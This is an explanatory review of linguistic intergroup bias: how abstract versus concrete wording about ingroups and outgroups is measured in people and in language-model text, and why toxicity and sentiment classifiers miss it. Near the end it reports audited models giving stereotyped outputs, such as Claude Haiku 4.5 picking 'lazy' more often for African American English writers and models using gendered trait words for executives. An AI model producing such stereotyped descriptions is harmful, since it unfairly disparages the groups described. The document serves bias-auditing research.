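# Measuring linguistic intergroup bias in text generated by language models

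## What linguistic intergroup bias is

Linguistic intergroup bias (LIB) is a pattern in how people describe members of social groups. People tend to use abstract words that name a lasting trait, such as "generous" or "rude", when someone from their own group behaves well or someone from another group behaves badly. They tend to use concrete words that report a single act when someone from their own group behaves badly or an outsider behaves well. *Language use in intergroup contexts* (Maass, 1989) first described the pattern, based on three experiments. *Automating the Detection of Linguistic Intergroup Bias Through Computerized Language Analysis* (Collins and Boyd, 2025) reports that researchers have since found such biases in conversations, courtrooms and the media, and in several languages. Speakers show these biases without intending to or noticing. Language models learn to write from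 human text, so they may reproduce the pattern.

Any attempt to measure it depends on what "abstract" means here, and the meaning is narrower than the everyday one.

### The linguistic category model

Suppose that one person, A, strikes another, B. A witness could report it in any of these ways, from the most concrete to the most abstract:

| Wording | Word type | What the word does |
|---|---|---|
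| A hits B | Descriptive action verb | Names one act with a fixed physical feature |
| A hurts B | Interpretive action verb | Names a class of acts that may look nothing like each other |
| A hates B | State verb | Names a feeling or thought with no clear beginning or end |
| A is aggressive | Adjective | Names a property of the person |
| A is a bully | Noun | Puts the person in a category |

The first four steps make up the linguistic category model (LCM), a general scheme for the words people use about each other. Semin and Fiedler (1988) proposed it in *The Cognitive Functions of Linguistic Categories in Describing Persons*, along with tests for telling the verbs apart. "Kick" and "phone" are descriptive action verbs because kicking always involves a foot and phoning always involves a phone. "Help" is an interpretive action verb because it can mean lending money or holding a ladder, and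 no physical feature is common to every case. State verbs usually sound awkward in the progressive form. English speakers say "he believes in Santa Claus" and avoid "he is believing in Santa Claus."

Semin and Fiedler distinguish the two kinds of action verb by the physical feature. They also considered using whether a verb carries praise or blame, as "help" and "cheat" plainly do, but decided against it because "kiss" and "kick" have overtones too. A few verbs are still hard to classify, since "accuse" and "praise" can name either something a person said or an attitude the person holds, depending on the context.

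Readers draw different conclusions from each step. Semin and Fiedler gave 80 students at the University of Sussex bare sentences such as "S visits someone" and "S is successful." The students rated how much each sentence revealed about the person, how enduring a quality it expressed, how verifiable it was, how likely it was to cause disagreement, and how much it revealed about a specific situation. They rated adjectives as the most revealing about the person, the most enduring, the most open to dispute, and the least informative about the situation. They rated descriptive action verbs at the opposite end on every question.

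From these ratings alone, a statistical procedure put 61 of the 72 words in the right category, and all but one of the misses landed in a neighboring category. The ratings didn't fully follow the expected order, because the students thought state verbs even harder to verify than adjectives. This makes sense, since only A knows whether A hates B. In a repeat with 40 more typical words, the procedure got 39 right and misplaced only "aggressive," which it classed as a state verb. The four steps hold well on average, but the ratings for an individual word can still place it one step away from its grammatical category.

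State verbs also differ from action verbs in where readers look for the cause. Earlier research reviewed by Semin and Fiedler found that people who read "Bob helps Mike" look for the cause in Bob, while people who read "Ted likes Paul" look for it in Paul. "A hates B" is more abstract than "A hurts B," but by this finding it leads readers to look for the cause in B. A more abstract verb therefore doesn't always put more of the responsibility on the subject of the sentence.

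"A hits B" describes one occasion. "A is aggressive" also covers occasions the speaker never saw and some that haven't happened yet, so a listener who accepts it will expect more aggression from A. Beukeboom (2025), in *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, treats this kind of generalization, across situations and across time, as central to how language passes on stereotypes.

Adjectives also lead people to infer other traits. In a further experiment by Semin and Fiedler, 90 students judged how likely an extravert, an introvert or a manipulative schemer was to show various behaviors and traits at a seminar, a party or a business deal. A separate group rated how similar the words were in meaning. For descriptive action verbs, similarity in meaning barely predicted which judgments went together (an average correlation of 0.05). The correlation rose with each more abstract category of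 word, reaching 0.39 for adjectives. So part of what people conclude from a trait word comes from its similarity in meaning to other words, without any further evidence about the person.

The place of nouns on the abstraction scale is disputed. Semin and Fiedler left them out of their studies because a speaker who uses a noun such as "thief" usually takes it for granted that the person is a thief and asserts something else, as in "the thief felt remorse." When the sentence asserts that the noun applies, as in "the young man is the thief," they were willing to treat the noun as a kind of adjective. On that view, "A is a bully" is as abstract as "A is aggressive."

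Collins and Boyd report that other researchers want to add nouns as a fifth and most abstract type. Intuitively, a person can be a little aggressive, or aggressive and also kind, but either is or isn't a bully. Published scoring methods differ on whether they count nouns, so the same description can score as more or less abstract depending on the method.

### How group and desirability combine

The LCM itself does not involve groups. The LIB appears when a speaker's position on the scale shifts with both the group membership of the person described and the valence of the behavior, meaning whether it is desirable or undesirable. The ingroup is the group that the speaker belongs to or speaks for, and an outgroup is any group that the speaker does not belong to.

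Take a speaker from the invented town of Alder, who describes one man from Alder and one from neighboring Birch. Both men carried a neighbor's bags upstairs, and both stepped ahead of other people in a queue. A speaker with a strong LIB would put it like this:

| | Desirable behavior | Undesirable behavior |
|---|---|---|
| **Ingroup (Alder)** | Abstract: "The Alder man is helpful." | Concrete: "The Alder man stepped ahead of two people in the queue." |
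| **Outgroup (Birch)** | Concrete: "The Birch man carried a neighbor's bags upstairs." | Abstract: "The Birch man is rude." |

All four sentences could be fair reports, and the speaker describes one good deed and one bad deed by each man. But a listener concludes that the Alder man is a helpful person who once jumped a queue, and that the Birch man is a rude person who once carried some bags. A speaker from Birch would swap the abstract and concrete wordings in every cell.

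To detect this bias, researchers look for an interaction, as Collins and Boyd explain, in which the gap in abstraction between descriptions of desirable and undesirable behavior differs between the two groups. A single cell is not evidence of bias, because some people use adjectives whatever they are describing and would call both men rude and both men helpful.

### Bias toward the expected

A similar pattern, the linguistic expectancy bias (LEB), is the tendency to describe behavior more abstractly when it fits a stereotype than when it does not, regardless of the speaker's group. Collins and Boyd illustrate it with the stereotype that men are better than women at math. A man who solves a problem "is a genius," while a woman who solves the same problem "writes the answer." The speaker could be a man or a woman, and solving the problem is desirable in both cases, so neither group loyalty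 nor desirability explains the difference.

How abstractly a behavior is described also affects how readers explain it. In three experiments in *How do we communicate stereotypes?* (Wigboldus, Semin and Spears, 2000), some participants wrote messages about behavior that did or did not fit expectations, and others read them. Readers attributed expected behavior more to the person's character, and less to the circumstances, than they did unexpected behavior. The abstraction of the messages accounted for this effect, so a writer can pass a stereotype on to a reader without stating it.

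The LIB and the LEB usually predict the same wording. Fiedler, Bluemke and colleagues (2003) point out in *On the different uses of linguistic abstractness* that most people expect better of their own group than of others, so desirable ingroup behavior is usually also expected ingroup behavior. Distinguishing the two biases requires a group that holds an unflattering stereotype of itself, as northern Italians do. Preliminary surveys for one set of experiments found wide agreement that northerners are industrious but also materialistic and intolerant, and that southerners are hospitable and warm but also sexist and intrusive.

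Suppose a speaker from Milan describes a Milanese colleague who skipped a friend's wedding to close a sale. Under the LIB, the speaker should describe this concretely, as in "He worked on the day of the wedding," because it is undesirable behavior by an ingroup member. Under the LEB, the speaker should describe it abstractly, as in "He is materialistic," because it fits the stereotype of northerners. The two also conflict when the speaker describes a southerner's hospitality. The LIB implies concrete language because the behavior is desirable and the southerner belongs to the outgroup, while the LEB implies abstract language because hospitality fits the stereotype of southerners.

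| A northern Italian describes | Wording under the LIB | Wording under the LEB |
|---|---|---|
| A northerner's hard work | Abstract | Abstract |
| A northerner's materialism | Concrete | Abstract |
| A southerner's hospitality | Concrete | Abstract |
| A southerner's sexism | Abstract | Abstract |

Only the middle two rows can separate the two biases, so a study that omits such cases cannot show which one it has found. *Linguistic intergroup bias* (Maass, 1995) made the comparison with northern and southern Italians and found that wording depended on whether the behavior was expected, regardless of whether it was good or bad. Fiedler and colleagues suggested that the name "linguistic intergroup bias" "may have been a misnomer," though they allowed that ingroup favoritism may contribute.

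### Two proposed causes

There are two explanations for these two patterns. The older one is motivational. People draw part of their self-regard from the groups they belong to, and praising the ingroup and blaming the outgroup in abstract terms protects the ingroup's reputation. If that is right, the bias should grow when the group's standing is threatened. Maass (1996), in *Linguistic intergroup bias*, found that the bias was larger in participants whose group identity the experimenters had threatened, both among hunters and environmentalists and among northern and southern Italians.

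The other explanation is that speakers try to give listeners the information they need and no more. A single trait word is enough to describe behavior that everyone expects, while surprising behavior calls for detail about what happened. On this account, the LIB is mostly a by-product of people expecting good behavior from their own group, and it can occur without any loyalty to that group.

Fiedler and colleagues favor expectation as the main factor but acknowledge that this account is weak in places. Researchers arrived at it after the fact, to explain results they had first interpreted as favoritism, and no established law of communication requires people to describe expected things abstractly. People can also use abstract language for things their audience doesn't expect. Someone who warns a newcomer about a dangerous stranger will say "he is dangerous" because the newcomer doesn't know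 it yet. A referee writing about a job applicant the reader doesn't know will use many trait words for the same reason.

Their own experiment produced both effects at once. Seventy-five students at Heidelberg and Trier wrote about East Germans for a fictitious Swedish student named Eskil, whose booklet made it clear that he either liked or disliked them. The students wrote more abstractly on topics where they described typical East German behavior, as the LEB predicts, and also when what they wrote contradicted Eskil's opinion. "Expected" can thus mean typical of the person described, which raised abstraction, or already believed by the reader, which lowered it. The same writer may therefore describe the same behavior differently for different readers, so part of the explanation is missing when a text doesn't show who its reader was.

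This is one reason why text alone rarely reveals the cause. A researcher can count the adjectives and verbs in a set of descriptions, but the descriptions usually don't show whether the writers felt that their group was under threat or found the behavior typical. Choosing behaviors like the northerner's materialism helps, because the two accounts predict different words for them. But if writers showed a clear LIB for behaviors with no stereotype attached, they might be protecting their group or might simply expect the best of it in general, so the expectation account could also explain that result.

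Collins and Boyd conclude that language alone cannot show whether a motivational or a cognitive process produced the bias. They settle for an interpretation compatible with both, which is that people describe behavior abstractly when it agrees with what they already believe or feel about a group, and concretely when it does not. To tell the causes apart, researchers need an experiment that changes one of them, as the threat experiments did.

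### Negation as another marker

Negation, like word type, can show that something went against the speaker's expectations. People say "the train was not late this morning" when the train is usually late. Beukeboom, Finkenauer and Wigboldus (2010) found in *The Negation Bias* that people prefer negations when they describe behavior that goes against a stereotype. For example, they might call a garbage man who does well on an IQ test "not stupid" but a professor with the same score "smart." Readers of the negated descriptions saw the behavior as an exception and attributed it more to the circumstances than to the person. Saying "not stupid" also brings up the stereotype, even though the speaker is denying that it applies.

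The effect seems to extend beyond Dutch, the language of the original experiments. *The Negation Bias in Stereotype Maintenance* (Beukeboom, Burgers and colleagues, 2019) repeated one of those experiments with new materials and 693 participants in English, Dutch, Hungarian, Finnish and Serbian, and found the bias in all five languages.

The LCM also misses the effect of negation. It classifies words by type, so it puts "he is smart" and "he is not stupid" at the same level of abstraction because both use an adjective. Yet readers take the first to describe a stable trait and the second to describe something closer to a one-off, which is the distinction the scale is meant to capture. Researchers have therefore studied negation as a separate bias, and *The Negation Bias in Large Language Models* (Wang, Sommerauer and Bloem, 2025) presents experiments designed to look for it in language models.

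## How well the effect is established in human language

An auditor's finding that a language model describes outsiders' faults in trait words matters because psychologists have learned that speakers do this too and that listeners draw conclusions from it. Experiments have produced the LIB in speakers many times, though often in Italy and under conditions that favor it. The evidence about listeners is more limited, and some of it conflicts with this claim.

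### Experiments on speakers

*The Linguistic Intergroup Bias* (Harris, 1998) describes the first experiment by Maass and her colleagues, which tested members of rival horse-racing teams from northern Italian villages that compete every year. Participants looked at drawings of a person doing something desirable or undesirable, such as throwing away litter or drugging a horse. The person wore the colors of either the participant's own team or a rival team. For each drawing, participants picked one of four sentences, one for each step of the LCM. Their choices followed the LIB for both desirable and undesirable behavior.

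Because the drawings show everyone the same acts, differences in wording can't come from differences in what the two groups did. But the participants never had to describe the acts in their own words, as a language model being audited usually does.

In a second experiment, participants wrote their own descriptions and trained judges coded them. Maass reported the same result as before, but the averages Harris describes fit the LIB only for the outgroup. Participants described rivals' bad behavior abstractly and their good behavior concretely, as the LIB predicts. They described their own side's behavior abstractly whether it was good or bad, and if anything slightly more abstractly when it was bad. The two accounts are compatible, because a large gap for the outgroup and almost none for the ingroup still produce an interaction. But the free descriptions showed no sign that people used concrete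 language to protect their own group.

Harris reports a similarly lopsided result from Italian sports pages. In two newspapers' reports on the national soccer team, coders found that journalists tended to praise the opponents concretely and criticize them abstractly. Their comments about Italy's own players were mostly concrete, whether favorable or unfavorable. In both of these studies, where people chose their own words, the bias came from how they described the outgroup.

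Whether the LIB appears also depends on what people are asked. Lazzarato asked residents of two towns with a history of rivalry for summary statements about their own town or the other one, and found no LIB. The LIB did appear when residents described specific things that people from the towns had done. On this evidence, asking a person or a language model what the people of a town are like is a poor way to look for the LIB.

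The 1995 experiments by Maass supported expectation over group loyalty as the explanation. The comparison of regional stereotypes involved 151 northern and southern Italians, and another experiment involved 192 people but no groups. In the experiment without groups, participants read that someone was sociable or intellectual, looked at a cartoon of that person behaving in or out of character, and picked one of four sentences. They chose more abstract sentences for behavior that was in character, whether it was good or bad. Loyalty can't explain this, since participants had no group to be loyal to. In another study that Harris reviews, both men and women used more abstract language for a man doing something typically masculine than for a woman doing the same thing, and both favored abstract language for women behaving in typically feminine ways. In this study, the result was the same whether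 participants chose a sentence or wrote one.

Group loyalty does seem to contribute to the bias, since the bias grows under threat. Maass's threat experiments involved 160 hunters and environmentalists and 212 northern and southern Italians. The hunters and environmentalists read either a hostile or a friendly statement that supposedly came from the other side, and the bias appeared even after the friendly one. Those who showed a stronger bias had higher self-esteem afterwards, but not beforehand, which fits the idea that talking this way makes people feel better about themselves and their group.

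In two experiments reported in *When Do We Communicate Stereotypes?*, Wigboldus, Spears and Semin (2005) found that the linguistic expectancy bias (LEB) was especially strong when either the person described or the recipient of the message belonged to an outgroup. A text with no definite speaker or audience may therefore contain less of this bias.

Maass (1996), in *Implicit Versus Explicit Strategies of Out-Group Discrimination*, concluded that people can fairly easily avoid discriminating when they hand out rewards, but have considerably more difficulty controlling the small differences in abstraction that make up the bias. She therefore proposed the LIB as a measure of prejudice in people who want to look fair. An indirect instruction can still change people's wording. Scaffidi Abbate, Giammusso and Boca, in *The Effect of Perspective-Taking on Linguistic Intergroup Bias*, asked participants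 to complete a short dialogue about an Italian or a Maghrebian character. Those who had first taken the Maghrebian's perspective described that character in less abstract terms.

### Null results and the size of the effect

Dividing people into groups is not enough to produce the LIB. In *The Language of Bias*, Harris (1993) sorted participants into two arbitrary groups and showed them drawings of members of each group behaving well or badly. Participants rated their own group higher on favorable traits, yet they picked mostly concrete sentences for members of both groups. People can evidently favor their own group without showing it in their choice of verbs and adjectives. Harris took this as support for the expectation account, because participants could hardly have had expectations about groups that had just been created.

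In her later work, Harris added competition. In one experiment with 143 students, she told some of them that doing well on a memory task would let their group leave before the other one. The results supported none of her predictions, and she suspected that the competition had affected the students in a way she hadn't intended. Her other experiment, with 256 students, used a more realistic conflict. The students heard that their university would begin offering scholarships to senior citizens, and some also heard that this would reduce financial aid for students like them. They showed a linguistic bias whether or not their own aid was at stake, but only for behavior typical of the group they were describing. An auditor who chose behaviors without regard to stereotypes could easily miss a bias like this.

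There seems to be no published meta-analysis of the LIB, so there is no pooled estimate of its size. Much of the early evidence is also hard to inspect. Harris noted in 1993 that many follow-up experiments were known only from a summary chapter and a conference paper. Effect estimates tend to be too large in research areas with modest samples and few independent replications, and this could be true of the LIB.

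A related theory, construal-level theory, has replicated poorly. It holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant from them in time, in space or socially. *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction* (2026) reports tests of the theory repeated across many laboratories. The effect of distance in time fell from 0.92 standard deviations in the original study to 0.08, and the effect of distance in space fell from 0.55 to 0.04.

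LIB experiments may share a problem found in pretests for *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction*, which did not test the LIB itself. In those pretests, the abstract and concrete answer options also differed in valence. Social distance at first appeared to make people choose more concrete options, against the theory (an effect of −0.27), but the effect was practically zero once the researchers controlled for valence. In an LIB experiment, "is aggressive" is both more abstract and harsher than "hits," so a participant who just wanted to say the worst about a rival would choose it. The results on regional stereotypes are harder to explain this way, since northern and southern Italians used abstract language even for their own group's typical faults.

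Favoritism in tone certainly exists, and its size is better known. In *A psycholinguistic study of intergroup bias and its cultural propagation* (Schmidtke and Kuperman, 2024), participants saw three words that supposedly described their own group or another group and added three more. On a nine-point scale of positivity (valence), the added words averaged 5.92 for people's own group and 5.34 for the other, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. This is a difference in valence, so it can't serve as an estimate of the LIB, but it is a reason to check whether the abstract words in a study are also the more extreme ones.

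### Newspapers, tweets and fan forums

Outside the laboratory, the most direct support comes from newspapers. In *Evidence of Linguistic Intergroup Bias in U.S. Print News Coverage of Immigration* (2017), Dragojevic and colleagues analyzed every print newspaper article on immigration from Mexico published in Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas during one year. Negative statements outnumbered positive ones in all four states, and the imbalance was greater in statements about the outgroup in every state except California. The statements also differed in abstraction as the LIB predicts.

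These were real articles, written with no experimenter present. But unlike the people who described drawings, the journalists were not all describing the same acts. Some of the difference in abstraction could come from which events and topics newspapers chose to cover for each group. Stock phrases may also contribute. A phrase like "illegal immigrant" puts a negative adjective next to the outgroup every time a newspaper prints it, so a single house style rule could look like thousands of separate choices.

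Anolli, Zurloni and Riva (2006), in *Linguistic Intergroup Bias in Political Communication*, analyzed another source of unscripted or half-scripted speech, Italian politicians' debates and interviews from before a round of provincial elections. They added nouns to the LCM because people usually convey stereotypes with nouns. They concluded that politicians described political groups more through stereotypes than through traits. A scale that stops at adjectives would miss some of this stereotyping.

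The results from the US Congress look less favorable. In *Counterfactual Probing for the Influence of Affect and Specificity on Intergroup Bias*, Govindarajan, Mahowald and colleagues (2023) studied tweets in which members of Congress mentioned one another. They counted a tweet as ingroup speech if both politicians belonged to the same party. To work at scale, they replaced both components of the LIB. They used affect, meaning how the writer seemed to feel about the person mentioned, instead of desirability, and specificity, meaning the level of detail in the whole tweet, instead of the LCM. Annotators judged affect with the mentioned person's name hidden, and a program scored specificity from 1 to 5.

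In their tweets, politicians wrote somewhat more warmly about their own side (a correlation of 0.2 between affect and shared party). Specificity was almost unrelated to party (−0.07, or −0.13 without the tweets that had middling scores).

The small correlation between specificity and party is little evidence for or against the LIB. The LIB predicts that tweets about the ingroup will be vaguer when they are friendly and more specific when they are hostile, and that tweets about the outgroup will show the opposite pattern. If friendly and hostile tweets were equally common in both groups, these tendencies would cancel out, and the correlation would be zero however strong the bias was. About three quarters of the tweets were friendly, so the LIB predicts slightly vaguer tweets about the ingroup overall, which matches the direction of the correlation. But a general habit of writing vaguely about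 party colleagues would produce the same result.

Govindarajan and colleagues looked for the interaction indirectly. They trained a language model to predict from a tweet whether the two politicians shared a party, then altered the model's internal representation of the tweets to make it more or less specific and checked whether the predictions changed. Under the LIB, lower specificity should make the model more likely to predict "same party" for friendly tweets and "different party" for hostile ones. Lower specificity made it more likely to predict "same party" for both, and higher specificity had no effect.

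This shows which cues a classifier uses, and only indirectly how politicians write. The training also damaged the model's command of English. When a tweet began with "Happy," followed by a gap and a politician's name, the original model predicted "birthday" for the gap, while the trained one predicted "sworn." The researchers mention this damage as a possible reason for the missing interaction.

The result is therefore mostly evidence against using specificity as a proxy for abstraction. A sentence's level of detail doesn't determine how abstract it is. "Doe is a tireless champion of the 312 dairy farms in our district" is detailed, but it is also abstract because it puts Doe in a category. "Doe voted" is more concrete because it names a single act, even though it gives hardly any detail. Testing whether the LIB holds in Congress would require scoring the tweets with the LCM and comparing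 the four combinations of group and affect directly.

In a later project, *Do they mean 'us'?*, Govindarajan, Zang and colleagues (2024) replaced affect with a team's chance of winning, which needs no human judgment. They collected more than six million comments that fans posted online during American football games, and matched each comment to the team's chance of winning at that moment. A language model then tagged references to teams and players in 100,000 of the comments. The better a team's chances were, the less often its fans referred to it. The researchers describe this as fans abstracting away from their own group when things go well, and present it as a complement to the LIB.

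But leaving a team out of a sentence is different from describing it with a trait word. Govindarajan and colleagues also observe that fans whose team is winning write shorter and more excited comments, and shorter comments have less room for references of any kind. The forums are also not well suited to testing for the LIB, because they contain little text about the outgroup. In the hand-labeled comments, about 76% of the references were to the fans' own team and only about 15% were to the opponent.

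### When more verbs mean more agency

Psychologists have also described a "verb intergroup bias," in which people use more verbs about their own group than about other groups. They interpret it as a sign of agency, because verbs present people as doing things. Since action verbs are at the concrete end of the LCM, this seems to contradict the LIB. It does so only for desirable behavior:

| Behavior | Under the LIB | Under the verb intergroup bias | Same prediction? |
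|---|---|---|---|
| Ingroup, desirable | Fewer action verbs | More verbs | No |
| Ingroup, undesirable | More action verbs | More verbs | Yes |
| Outgroup, desirable | More action verbs | Fewer verbs | No |
| Outgroup, undesirable | Fewer action verbs | Fewer verbs | Yes |

A study of praise alone, such as recommendation letters, might find concrete language about the ingroup and seem to refute the LIB. A study with all four combinations of group and desirability is less vulnerable to this problem, because the extra verbs should appear in descriptions of both good and bad ingroup behavior. Suppose a speaker with an LIB has an average abstraction score of 3.0 for desirable ingroup behavior and 2.6 for undesirable ingroup behavior, and the reverse for the outgroup. If extra verbs lower both ingroup scores by 0.3, they become 2.7 and 2.3. The gap between them is still 0.4, so the interaction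 hasn't changed. But a comparison of desirable behavior alone would now show a difference of 0.1 between the groups instead of 0.4.

Simply counting verbs can also mislead, because state verbs are abstract. "We love our town" adds a verb without making the text concrete.

In *Linguistic Intergroup Bias and Implicit Attributions*, Arcuri and Maass (1993) gave participants short episodes and a choice between explanations, where the more abstract explanation placed less responsibility on its subject. Harris describes an episode in which a man called Paul gets into a fight with another spectator at a basketball game. "Paul threatened him" presents Paul as the cause but suggests something brief. "Paul despised him" suggests something lasting but, like other sentences with state verbs, presents its subject as less of a cause. People who wanted to blame an outsider for the fight would be expected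 to choose "threatened."

Participants used more state verbs for bad behavior by the outgroup and more action verbs for bad behavior by the ingroup. They therefore described the outgroup's bad behavior more abstractly, even though this gave their own members the more active part. Harris points out that the experiment left out both ends of the abstraction scale, descriptive action verbs and adjectives, and didn't measure how much responsibility the participants thought each verb implied. The experiment shows that abstraction can outweigh agency in the middle of the scale, where the two conflict most sharply.

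### What readers infer

The best-supported claim about readers is that abstract wording makes behavior look like part of someone's character. In *How do we communicate stereotypes?*, the messages that had this effect came from other participants, so the differences in abstraction that arise spontaneously are large enough to affect readers. Collins and Clément (2018) report in *An inconclusive study comparing the effect of concrete and abstract descriptions* that when they varied the abstraction themselves in an earlier experiment, more abstract descriptions led to more stereotypical impressions and stronger attributions to character. They also review a study by Geschke and colleagues in which people who read abstractly worded news articles gave higher estimates of criminal behavior and showed more subtle prejudice, but not more blatant prejudice.

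Readers might pick up this bias from the media. Collins and Clément cite research by Gorham in which heavy consumers of media described a Black person in a crime story more abstractly, while light consumers did not. This is only a correlation, and a later thesis by Ewell found that news stories did not change readers' implicit attitudes.

The evidence is much less clear for behavior that goes against a stereotype, which speakers should describe concretely according to the LIB and the LEB. The usual argument is that concrete wording ties the behavior to one occasion and so leaves the reader's stereotype intact. But concrete details are easier to verify and remember, and Geschke and colleagues found in 2007 that they can also be more persuasive. Their participants read about Bruni, a 74-year-old grandmother who took part in an amateur triathlon. Readers thought she was more athletic, and more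 likely to do sports in the future, if the article said that she works out regularly than if it said that she is athletic. This may be because people take "athletic" to mean "athletic for her age."

Collins and Clément tested that explanation with 133 students at the University of Ottawa. Some read a concrete version of the article, some an abstract version and some a control version that left out most of the details about Bruni. The students then rated how athletic she was compared with other older people and, separately, with the general population. Her rating against the general population was 5.44 out of 7 in the concrete version, 5.55 in the abstract version and 4.71 in the control version. The difference between concrete and abstract was not statistically significant (p = 0.62). The two versions also led to similar expectations about her future sporting activity, and neither changed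 the students' belief that older people are unathletic.

So the students' answers supported neither Geschke's finding nor the argument that concrete wording protects a stereotype. But the experiment was a weak test. About 50 students read the concrete version and 44 the abstract one, and with groups of that size, there is a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The two articles also shared most of their text, including how far Bruni swam, cycled and ran and that she came 85th out of 145, so readers of the abstract version had plenty of concrete evidence too.

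An auditor therefore has more reason to worry about trait words for an outsider's bad behavior than about concrete accounts of an outsider's good behavior. The trait words probably make readers think worse of the person. It is far from certain that the concrete accounts do any harm, and they may help.

Readers may also draw conclusions about the writer from such wording. Porter and colleagues (2016) showed people a description of Peter, who had voted for either Barack Obama or John McCain. The favorable version described his kind behavior more abstractly (he "is helpful"), while the unfavorable version described it more concretely (he "pushes the wheelchair up the ramp") and used the more abstract language for his rude behavior instead. People who read the favorable version were more likely to guess that the writer shared Peter's politics, by about half a standard deviation.

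Attempts to replicate this finding have had mixed results. Chen (2024), in *Replication of Study 3 by Porter et al. (2016, Psychological Science)*, reports that an earlier replication with 168 participants failed. Chen's own replication, with 136 participants after exclusions, found the effect, at a little over 0.4 standard deviations. The effect was clear when Peter was a Democrat but not when he was a Republican, although the difference between those two results could be due to chance.

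The wording made almost no difference to how helpful Chen's participants expected Peter to be. They thought he would help in 64% of future situations after the favorable description and in 63% after the unfavorable one. If abstraction had worked as the theory says, it should have changed this judgment first. The participants may have guessed the writer's politics from something simpler, such as how friendly the writer sounded.

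## What toxicity and sentiment classifiers leave unmeasured

An auditor who suspects that a language model describes outsiders unfairly will probably first try a toxicity or sentiment classifier, which scores how offensive or negative a text is and can process millions of texts at little cost. But the LIB is a difference between descriptions of two groups, and none of those descriptions has to be offensive. A model can describe everyone politely and still present one man's late payment as an incident and another's as a character flaw.

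### What the classifiers predict

For most of the past decade, the standard toxicity classifier was Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. People labeled online comments as toxic or not, and Jigsaw trained a model to predict those labels from the text. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on a person's identity.

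The toxicity score runs from 0 to 1. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it reflects the model's confidence that a text is toxic, on the assumption that half of all texts are. It doesn't measure severity. Researchers often pick a cutoff, such as 0.7, and count the texts above it. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly used a related classifier, Toxic-BERT, to score each text on its own, then calculated the share of toxic texts for each gender, racial or religious group.

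Such shares do compare groups, but they can only show differences in what the classifier scores, and a toxicity classifier scores offensiveness rather than abstraction. Scoring one text at a time is only part of the problem, because a researcher can also score abstraction in each text and then compare the groups.

Sentiment classifiers predict whether a text's tone is positive, negative or neutral. Some combine word scores from a dictionary, and others learn from labeled sentences. Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026), in *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, ran three sentiment classifiers on the same 60,551 Reddit posts about social groups. Stanza, a neural network, rated 64% of the posts negative. VADER, a rule-based tool for social media, rated 35% negative, and TextBlob, which uses a dictionary developed on movie reviews, rated 20% negative. Adjusting for each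 tool's general leaning barely improved the agreement, so the tools also disagreed about which posts were negative.

Toxicity and sentiment classifiers don't measure whether a sentence generalizes. Hemmatian and colleagues label generalization separately from sentiment, and contrast "My gay neighbor kindly watered my plants while I was traveling" with "Gay people are nice." Both sentences are favorable, but the first describes one person's act and the second describes a whole category. The annotation guidelines for *GeniL* (2024), a multilingual dataset of generalizing language, likewise allow a generalization to be positive or negative. Describing one person with a trait word is also a generalization, but it generalizes across occasions instead of across people.

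### Two references for two tenants

Suppose a language model writes references for two tenants, one from each of the invented towns of Alder and Birch. Their records are identical. Each man paid the March rent nine days late, and each once helped a neighbor with her shopping. The model writes:

> The tenant from Alder moved in last year. He paid the March rent late. He is helpful to his neighbors.

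> The tenant from Birch moved in last year. He is unpunctual with the rent. He helped a neighbor with her shopping in March.

A toxicity classifier should score both references close to zero, because neither contains an insult, a threat or a slur, and neither would make anyone leave a discussion. Even if one scored 0.02 and the other 0.04, both would be far below any usual cutoff.

A broader definition of toxicity would not help much. *Jagged Judges* (2026) gave language models acting as toxicity judges a policy that covers "seemingly neutral statements" that harm a group, and its five-point scale puts implicit stereotyping in the middle. But a judge that reads only the Birch reference will find just a mild complaint about one tenant, because the reference doesn't show that the Alder tenant paid just as late and was described more gently.

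A sentiment classifier should also give the two references similar scores, because each contains one mild criticism and one piece of mild praise, in words of similar strength. If the scores differed, the reason might be trivial, such as a dictionary that lists "late" but not "unpunctual."

A landlord who read both references would still expect more late payments from the man from Birch. To detect the bias, an auditor has to compare how the model words the same facts for different people, preferably over many pairs. *A Just and Comprehensive Strategy for Using NLP to Address Online Abuse* (2019) called for methods to identify disparities in how groups are treated, as well as methods to detect subtle abuse.

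Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison on a small scale in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*. They gave models 15 sentences, each in both Standard American English and African American English, and asked for adjectives describing the writer. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "lazy" for 10 of the African American English versions and 3 of the standard ones. A single "lazy" would have shown little, since the model sometimes chose the word for the standard versions too.

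Comparing texts in pairs can still miss bias if the comparison is about tone. In *TriEval* (2026), a judge compared what four language models wrote about different demographic groups and found bias in 0% of cases. Yet two of the models consistently described male chief executives as confident and decisive and female ones as empathetic and collaborative. The judge didn't flag this because the descriptions scored about the same on sentiment and professionalism. An abstraction score would have missed it too, because all four words are adjectives. The stereotype is in which traits the models chose, so detecting it requires a different test.

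### How often detectors miss polite bias

No published study seems to have scored matched abstract and concrete descriptions with a toxicity classifier. The claim that these classifiers would miss the difference between the two descriptions therefore rests on how the classifiers work and on evidence about other kinds of subtle bias.

Some of that evidence comes from hostile arguments in polite language. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, used language models to turn 4,745 hateful posts into arguments that lead to the same conclusion without slurs or threats. One such argument states that groups that increase crime harm the community, adds that a certain group increases crime in the town, and leaves the reader to conclude that the group should go. They then tested 12 moderation systems:

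| Version of the post | Average share detected | GPT-5 mini | Llama Guard 3 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hateful post | 76.8% | 91.6% | 71.2% |
| Polite argument | 43.5% | 70.4% | 16.5% |
| Polite argument with a coded name for the group | 32.9% | 49.4% | 5.2% |
| Social media post with veiled hostility | 21.2% | 49.8% | 0.6% |

The last row probably makes the systems look worse than they are. When annotators checked 500 examples of each polite version, they confirmed the hostile message in 85% of the plain arguments but only 64% of the veiled posts. Su and colleagues also didn't measure false alarms, so a system that flagged everything would have had the best results.

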